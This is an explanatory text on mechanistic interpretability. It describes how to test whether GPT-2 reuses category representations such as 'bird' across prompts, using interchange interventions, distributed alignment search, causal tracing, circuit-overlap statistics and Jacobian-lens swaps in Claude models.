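A simple test needs two prompts with different answers, such as "A robin is a kind of" and "A robin's body is covered in". The researcher first checks that GPT-2 XL completes both correctly for most of the animals in the test. Using only the "kind of" prompt, the researcher then finds a direction v of length 1 that separates birds from fish, and fixes it along with the layer where the change will be made. In the "covered in" prompt, the researcher replaces the robin's value along v with a trout's:

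h′ = h_robin + v (v · h_trout − v · h_robin)

The rest of the vector for "robin" stays the same. If "scales" becomes more likely than "feathers", the model's prediction after "covered in" depends on a direction found with the other prompt.

Any large change to the residual stream can disturb a prediction, so the researcher has to repeat the test with other directions. In GPT-2 XL's 1,600 dimensions, a random direction typically captures only 1/√1600, or 2.5%, of the difference between the robin's vector and the trout's. Swapping the values along it would change almost nothing, so v could have a larger effect even if it were meaningless. The researcher should instead add a random vector as long as the change along v. The researcher should also test directions for other categories, such as one that separates tools from foods, to see whether any meaningful direction would have the same effect.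 With 99 control directions, v must have a larger effect than all of them for a p-value of .01.

The size of the effect also needs a ceiling, which is the effect of a direction found with the "covered in" prompt itself. Suppose this direction changes 75% of the predictions as intended, v changes 60%, and the controls change 5% (invented figures). The transferred share is then

(60 − 5) / (75 − 5) ≈ 79%

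If even the prompt's own direction does no better than the controls, the test can't show whether v is reused.

Two prompts that both call for a "yes" or "no" answer are a poor choice, because the intervention may simply push the model towards "yes". *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) acknowledges this limit in its comparison of a symbolic task with one in ordinary language. Both use a yes/no answer, so the tasks may share only the last step, which produces the answer, and not the way the model weighs the evidence.

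A category can also fail the test because context has moved its representation. Hu and colleagues found that context shifts each word in its own direction, and they describe steering with a single vector as a useful approximation that discards part of this structure. A researcher should therefore find v using several differently worded prompts. If v works in new wordings of the "kind of" prompt but not in the "covered in" prompt, a difference between the tasks explains the failure better than a difference in wording.

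### Replacing the bird in "robin"

Exchanging part of one input's activation for the same part of another's is called an interchange intervention. It is a form of patching, but it comes with a prediction about which answers should change and which shouldn't. In the robin example, the trout is the source and the robin is the base:

| Prompt | Normal answer | Expected answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
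| A robin is a kind of | bird | fish |
| A robin's body is covered in | feathers | scales |
| A robin breathes through its | lungs | gills |
| The color of a robin's breast is | red | red |

The last row is important because a red breast is a trait of robins, not of birds in general. If that answer changes too, the intervention may have replaced the whole word "robin" rather than just its category. If only the answer to the "kind of" prompt changes, the direction carries the label "bird" but not the information the model uses for feathers and lungs.

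A simple first choice for v is the difference between the average activations for birds and for fish. Distributed alignment search (DAS) instead learns which part of the activation to exchange. It rotates the activation with a matrix R, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with the corresponding ones from the source, and rotates the result back. Training adjusts R to make the model's answers match those the researcher expects. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of new examples on which the answers match.

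### Do robins inherit what is true of birds?

Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024), in *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, applied DAS to property inheritance, the inference that what is true of birds is also true of robins. They asked models, for example, whether robins are "daxable" if birds are. The made-up word prevents a model from relying on facts about robins from its training. Their 4,032 pairs of nouns covered 44 general categories, and in half the pairs one noun named a kind of the other.

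The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Mistral 7B, Llama 3 8B and two Gemma 2 models. A model might answer "yes" because a robin is a bird or only because the two are similar, so they needed pairs in which category membership and similarity don't match. One of their similarity measures came from people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. By this measure, "bee" is closer to "bird" (.92) than "penguin" is (.82). On pairs chosen with this measure, the models answered 79% to 85% of the questions correctly, but their preference for "yes" also rose with similarity (correlations of .59 to .68).

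The researchers looked for a subspace that represents whether one noun is a kind of the other. Swapping it between a question about birds and robins and one about birds and orchids should reverse the answers. They trained DAS on 3,000 examples and tested it on the rest. As a control, they trained it to produce the irrelevant words "chart" and "view" instead of "yes" and "no". The control always worked less well. The effects were strongest at the last token of the more specific noun, at about layer 10 in Mistral and layers 10 to 20 in the larger Gemma model.

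The best accuracy was .80 to .85 on ordinary pairs, but only .63 to .67 on hard ones, where the members were dissimilar and the non-members similar. Without an intervention, the score would be about .50, because the source and the base have the same correct answer half of the time. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude that category membership and similarity are entangled in these subspaces. But an answer counts as correct only if it matches the true category, so the models' own mistakes also lower the score. If half of the pairs were hard and a model with 80% accuracy got all the easy ones right, it would get only 60% of the hard ones right even without an intervention. The drop is therefore good evidence that similarity affects the models' answers, but weaker evidence that DAS found a representation that mixes similarity with category membership.

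The study also used the same kind of question to find and test each subspace. The subspace represents the relation between two nouns rather than the category "bird". To test reuse, one could apply the fixed subspace to a different kind of prompt, such as "Robins belong to the group of animals called", and check whether the continuation changes.

### Where GPT-2 processes facts about birds and dogs

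Burger, Hu and Le (2024), in *Beyond Individual Facts*, asked whether related facts depend on the same layers in GPT-2 medium, large and XL. GPT-3.5 wrote most of the roughly 122,000 facts in their dataset, which covers birds, dogs, human organ systems and car systems. The bird and dog facts follow biological classification, with separate sets for the American crow, its genus, its family and so on up to all organisms with complex cells.

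Burger and colleagues used causal tracing, which adds noise to the subject of a sentence so that the model no longer gives the correct answer. The method then restores the original activations in one part of the model and measures how much of the answer's probability returns. They tested each layer this way, using only the facts that the model completed correctly, which were 20% to 23% of the total for GPT-2 XL. They then ranked the layers by their effect for each group of facts and calculated how well the rankings agreed.

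The average correlations for the MLPs of GPT-2 XL were:

| Groups compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Different bird groups | .82 |
| Different dog groups | .76 |
| Birds and dogs | .79 |
| Different car systems | .66 |
| Different organ systems | .56 |
| Organ systems and car systems | .66 |
| Birds and car systems | .62 |
| Birds and a mixed set of older facts | .11 |

(The paper's text swaps the figures for different car systems and different organ systems; these are from its table.)

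The paper reports evidence of shared locations for related knowledge, especially for the bird and dog groups, and emphasises the contrast between .82 and .11. It reports weaker evidence for organ systems and car systems, where the facts concern parts of a whole. But birds and car systems also have a correlation of .62, and organ systems correlate more with car systems than with one another. The mixed set comes from an earlier study and mostly concerns people, places and companies, so its low correlation may reflect how the facts were written and what kind of answer they require. In GPT-2 medium, the correlations within a category (.88 to .92) are nearly the same as those between categories (.88 to .91). The published figures for GPT-2 large are hard to use because three of its four within-category correlations are identical to its correlations with the mixed set, which looks like a copying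 error.

The layers with the largest effect don't follow the biological classification either. The effect peaks at layer 5 for the American crow, 4 for its genus, 16 for its family and 15 for birds as a whole. It also peaks at layer 4 or 5 for eight of the nine car systems. The average effects are generally below ten percentage points, and the authors say they don't know whether effects this small support firm conclusions.

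Even a much clearer pattern wouldn't show that the model reuses a category, because facts about crows and dogs could depend on different neurons in the same layer. Completing many of the facts also doesn't require identifying what category something belongs to. For example, one prompt is "Breathing efficiency varies with physical", and the expected completion is "fitness".

### The same attention heads for names and colors

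The clearest evidence of reuse inside GPT-2 comes from attention heads. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compared two tasks in GPT-2 medium. In the name task, the model reads that Matthew and Robert were at a school and that Robert gave a ring to someone, and it should continue with "Matthew". In the color task, it reads about a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and it should give the pencil's color.

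To find the heads responsible, the researchers replaced a head's output with its output on another input, but only along particular paths to later heads or to the prediction. In both tasks, early heads detect that a word has occurred before, and later "mover heads" copy a word from the text into the prediction. The steps in between differ. In the name task, "inhibition heads" steer the mover heads' attention away from the repeated name. In the color task, "content gatherer heads" pass on which object the question is about. When the researchers blocked these heads' attention to the question, accuracy fell from 49.6% to 35%, close to guessing among three colors. Doing the same to random heads in those layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

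Of the 32 heads in the two circuits, 25 (78%) were in both. Three were only in the color circuit. The four that were only in the name circuit were the three inhibition heads and one that makes the repeated name less likely. The inhibition heads were active in the color task too, but they spread their signal over all the colors, including the correct one.

Merullo and colleagues then made the four heads suppress the wrong colors, as they suppress the wrong name in the other task. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 93.7%, and the mover heads changed as expected from the name circuit. This shows that the later heads can use the signal for colors as well as names, which is stronger evidence than the overlap alone. The researchers supplied the information about which colors were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show that GPT-2 can produce this signal itself.

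In both tasks, GPT-2 reuses the operation of selecting one of several words and copying it. The same head can copy "Matthew" in one task and "blue" in the other without a category that includes both. Evidence that GPT-2 reuses a category would have to come from tasks that involve the same content but require different operations, such as using "bird" to predict both feathers and lungs.

### Numbers and months in GPT-2 small

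The distinction is less clear for numbers and months, because the shared operation may also need shared content. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation*, Lan, Torr and Barez (2023) tested GPT-2 on short sequences of numerals, number words and months, with 1,536 prompts for each type. Each prompt spread the items over short sentences, such as sentences about people born in February, March and April, and the model had to continue with the next item.

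To find the circuits, the researchers removed heads and MLPs one at a time, replacing each component's normal output with its average output on similar prompts whose numbers or months were in random order. They kept a component if removing it lowered performance too much. The table shows how much performance fell when they removed single heads from the combined circuit. "4.4" means head 4 in layer 4.

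| Head | Numerals | Number words | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44% | 79% | 52% |
| 4.4 | 33% | 34% | 73% |
| 7.11 | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| 9.1 | 35% | 28% | 43% |

Head 4.4 seems to detect neighbouring items in a sequence. In a prompt with ordered months and disordered numerals, it attended between the months but not between the numerals. Head 7.11 passes this information to the last token, where head 9.1 attends strongly to the most recent item. Lan and colleagues think that the MLP in layer 9 is then mainly responsible for finding the next item, since removing it lowered performance by more than 90% in all three tasks.

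These results support a shared operation, "find the next item". They don't show whether "three" and "March" share a representation of "third", because the MLP in layer 9 could use different neurons for numbers and months.

An interchange intervention could settle this. The researcher would find the part of a number word's vector that encodes its position in the sequence, then replace that part of the vector for "March" in a month prompt with the same part from "five". If the position is shared, GPT-2 should continue with "June", the month after the fifth. If it continues with "six", the swapped part also encodes that the word is a number. If it still predicts "April", the month circuit doesn't use this part.

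### How much overlap to expect by chance

Two circuits can share heads by accident. If they contain n_A and n_B of a model's N heads, and each is a random selection, the expected number of shared heads is

n_A · n_B / N

GPT-2 medium has 384 attention heads, 16 in each of its 24 layers. Merullo and colleagues' two circuits contain 29 and 28 of them. Random circuits of these sizes would share an average of 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2.1 heads, about 4% of the heads that appear in either circuit. The actual circuits share 25, far more than expected by chance. For three circuits, the expected number of heads common to all of them is n_A · n_B · n_C / N². Three random circuits with 30 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads each would have about 1.3 heads in common.

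Random heads are a weak baseline, however, for the same reason that random tokens are when comparing neurons' lists. Some heads may be important for almost any text. If 15 heads belonged to every circuit in GPT-2 medium, two unrelated circuits of 29 and 28 would share those 15 and about 14 × 13 / 369 ≈ 0.5 others. A better estimate uses circuits for many unrelated tasks. If q_h is the share of these circuits that contain head h, then two unrelated circuits should have about

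Σ q_h²

heads in common. Merullo and colleagues offer one comparison of this kind. They point out that the circuit for a task about later years has essentially no heads in common with the name circuit in GPT-2 small. This makes it less likely that general-purpose heads explain all of the 78%, but one other task is too few to estimate q_h.

Merullo and colleagues kept the most important 2% of heads at each stage of their search. A different threshold could change the overlap, so researchers should report the overlap and the chance value for several thresholds. Small changes to a task can matter too. According to *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Nainani and colleagues (2024) found that the name circuit is reused when the prompts are altered but gains extra input connections.

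### When a patch opens an unused pathway

Intervening on a direction or subspace can change the output as predicted even if the model doesn't normally use it. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, call this an interpretability illusion. It can also occur when DAS finds the direction or subspace.

Suppose an activation has two numbers. The first is 1 for birds and −1 for fish, and the second is 0 for every animal, so a robin is (1, 0) and a trout is (−1, 0). If later blocks read only the second number, the model doesn't use the category, even though the activation contains it.

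Now the researcher chooses the diagonal direction v = (.71, .71) and replaces the robin's value along it with the trout's. The difference between the two animals is (−2, 0), and its part along v is (−1, −1). The patched robin is therefore

(1, 0) + (−1, −1) = (0, −1)

The second number is now −1, a value it never has in normal use. The intervention changed it using the first number, which distinguishes the animals but has no effect on the model's output. The second number does affect the output, but it doesn't normally distinguish the animals. If a negative value makes "scales" more likely, the intervention will therefore appear to have found the model's representation of birds when it hasn't.

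Replacing the whole activation reveals the problem. The robin's activation becomes (−1, 0), so the second number stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. Patching one direction should rarely have a larger effect than patching the whole activation, so when it does, the one-direction result may be misleading. The researcher can also patch only the part of v that later blocks use. In the example, this is the second number, which is 0 for both animals, so the effect disappears.

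This check is especially important for MLP neurons. Each MLP in GPT-2 XL turns 6,400 activations into 1,600 numbers, so the activations can change in at least 4,800 independent directions without affecting the residual stream. A method that searches for an effective direction has many opportunities to combine one of these directions with a normally inactive pathway.

Wu and colleagues dispute parts of this argument in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under the definition, and they attribute the observed cases to how the subspaces were trained and evaluated. The objection is reasonable in that a direction isn't wrong just because later blocks ignore part of it. If the robin were (1, 1) and the trout (−1, −1), the same diagonal would be a good choice because the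 number that later blocks read would also distinguish the animals. Both sides' arguments give researchers reason to test the direction on new examples and to check that the part later blocks read varies with the category in ordinary text.

The reuse test makes an illusion less likely, because v can't be adjusted to the second task, but it doesn't rule one out. An inactive pathway that makes all fish-related words more likely would also change "feathers" to "scales" and "lungs" to "gills".

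Another precaution is to find the subspaces without using the model's answers. Huang and Hahn do this by looking for parts of the activation with mutually exclusive values, as when the subject of a sentence is either Alice or Bob. Their subspaces in GPT-2 small often hold the same kind of information across different inputs, like a variable in a program. Four of their five tests used the name task, and the fifth used the task about later years. They didn't test any piece of information in both tasks, so these results don't yet show reuse between tasks.

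### One country, several questions

The closest published experiment to a full reuse test is on Anthropic's Claude models. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues replaced "France" with "China" inside Claude Sonnet 4.5. They tested whether the same swap would make the model give China's capital, language and continent in prompts that still mention France.

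They found the directions with a method called the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it calculates how a small change at one token affects the final vectors at that token and all later ones, averaged over 1,000 texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Multiplying the unembedding matrix by J gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving an activation along the "France" direction makes the model more likely, on average, to say "France" now or later. The researchers computed the directions from general text and didn't fit them to any of the questions. The swap exchanges the activation's "France" and "China" values and leaves everything outside these two directions unchanged.

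The researchers tested countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions for each category and 12 swaps for each question. The expected answer became the model's top prediction in 76 of 192 trials (40%), and in 101 (53%) when they doubled the strength of the swap. The new answer had to rank above every other token in the vocabulary, so chance can't explain this success rate. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. They also tended to fail when the original word's direction was only weakly present.

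The "France" direction might work only because it contains some "Paris". The researchers tested this in a related experiment. They asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and replacing the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across such questions, swapping the unspoken intermediate word took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth. If the "spider" direction worked only because it contained some "8", the two swaps should have taken effect at the same depth.

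Reuse had limits even in Claude. The researchers gave it a Spanish passage and replaced the "Spanish" direction with the "French" one in the part of the prompt that contained the question. Asked for a famous author in the passage's language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. It also gave the French word for "hello" and the old French currency. But it still continued the passage in Spanish and detected an inserted French sentence. The "Spanish" direction was about equally present in all these tasks, so the model must have used other information about the language to continue the passage and detect the change. A probe that finds "Spanish" in every task can't show which tasks use that direction.

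A failed swap doesn't rule out a shared operation, as the number words show. GPT-2 small uses some of the same heads to continue number words and months. In Claude, swaps between number words often failed. Gurnee and colleagues suggest this may be because Claude calculates with small numbers elsewhere, or because its working representation of "three" doesn't lie along the direction for the word "three".

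### What doesn't carry back to GPT-2

The France and China experiment swaps two individual countries, so it doesn't test a category such as "country" or "animal". Spider and ant are categories, but very specific ones. None of these experiments changes only the "bird" part of the model's representation of "robin" and checks whether the model still treats the robin's breast as red.

The results also come from much more capable models than GPT-2. Swapping the intermediate word succeeded in 54% of trials in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in the larger Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, so even closely related models differ. In Rodriguez and colleagues' first experiments, models without instruction tuning were worse at property inheritance. GPT-2 isn't instruction-tuned and may be unable to answer the "daxable" questions, in which case there would be no behavior to explain with an intervention.

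Depth is another obstacle. In Claude, the directions from the Jacobian lens carried meaningful content only from about 38% to 92% of the way through the layers. The same range in GPT-2 XL would start at about layer 18, far above the two layers that Pichat's group studied. This doesn't prove that early layers lack reusable representations, because the lens may fail to find them. The same study found that Claude's MLPs amplify the lens directions up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but amplify the directions that single neurons write only about as much as random ones. If GPT-2 XL worked similarly, a widely used category would more likely lie along a direction shared by many neurons than in the output of one precursor.

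The method can be applied to GPT-2 XL, since it needs only the model's weights and a sample of text. A researcher could calculate the lens for GPT-2 XL, keep the countries and animals for which the model already answers several questions correctly, and repeat the swaps with random vectors of the same length. The lens covers only words that are single tokens, so many animal names would drop out. To test the category itself, the researcher would still need a direction like the one from birds to fish, because the lens direction for the word "bird" may not be part of how GPT-2 XL represents a robin.
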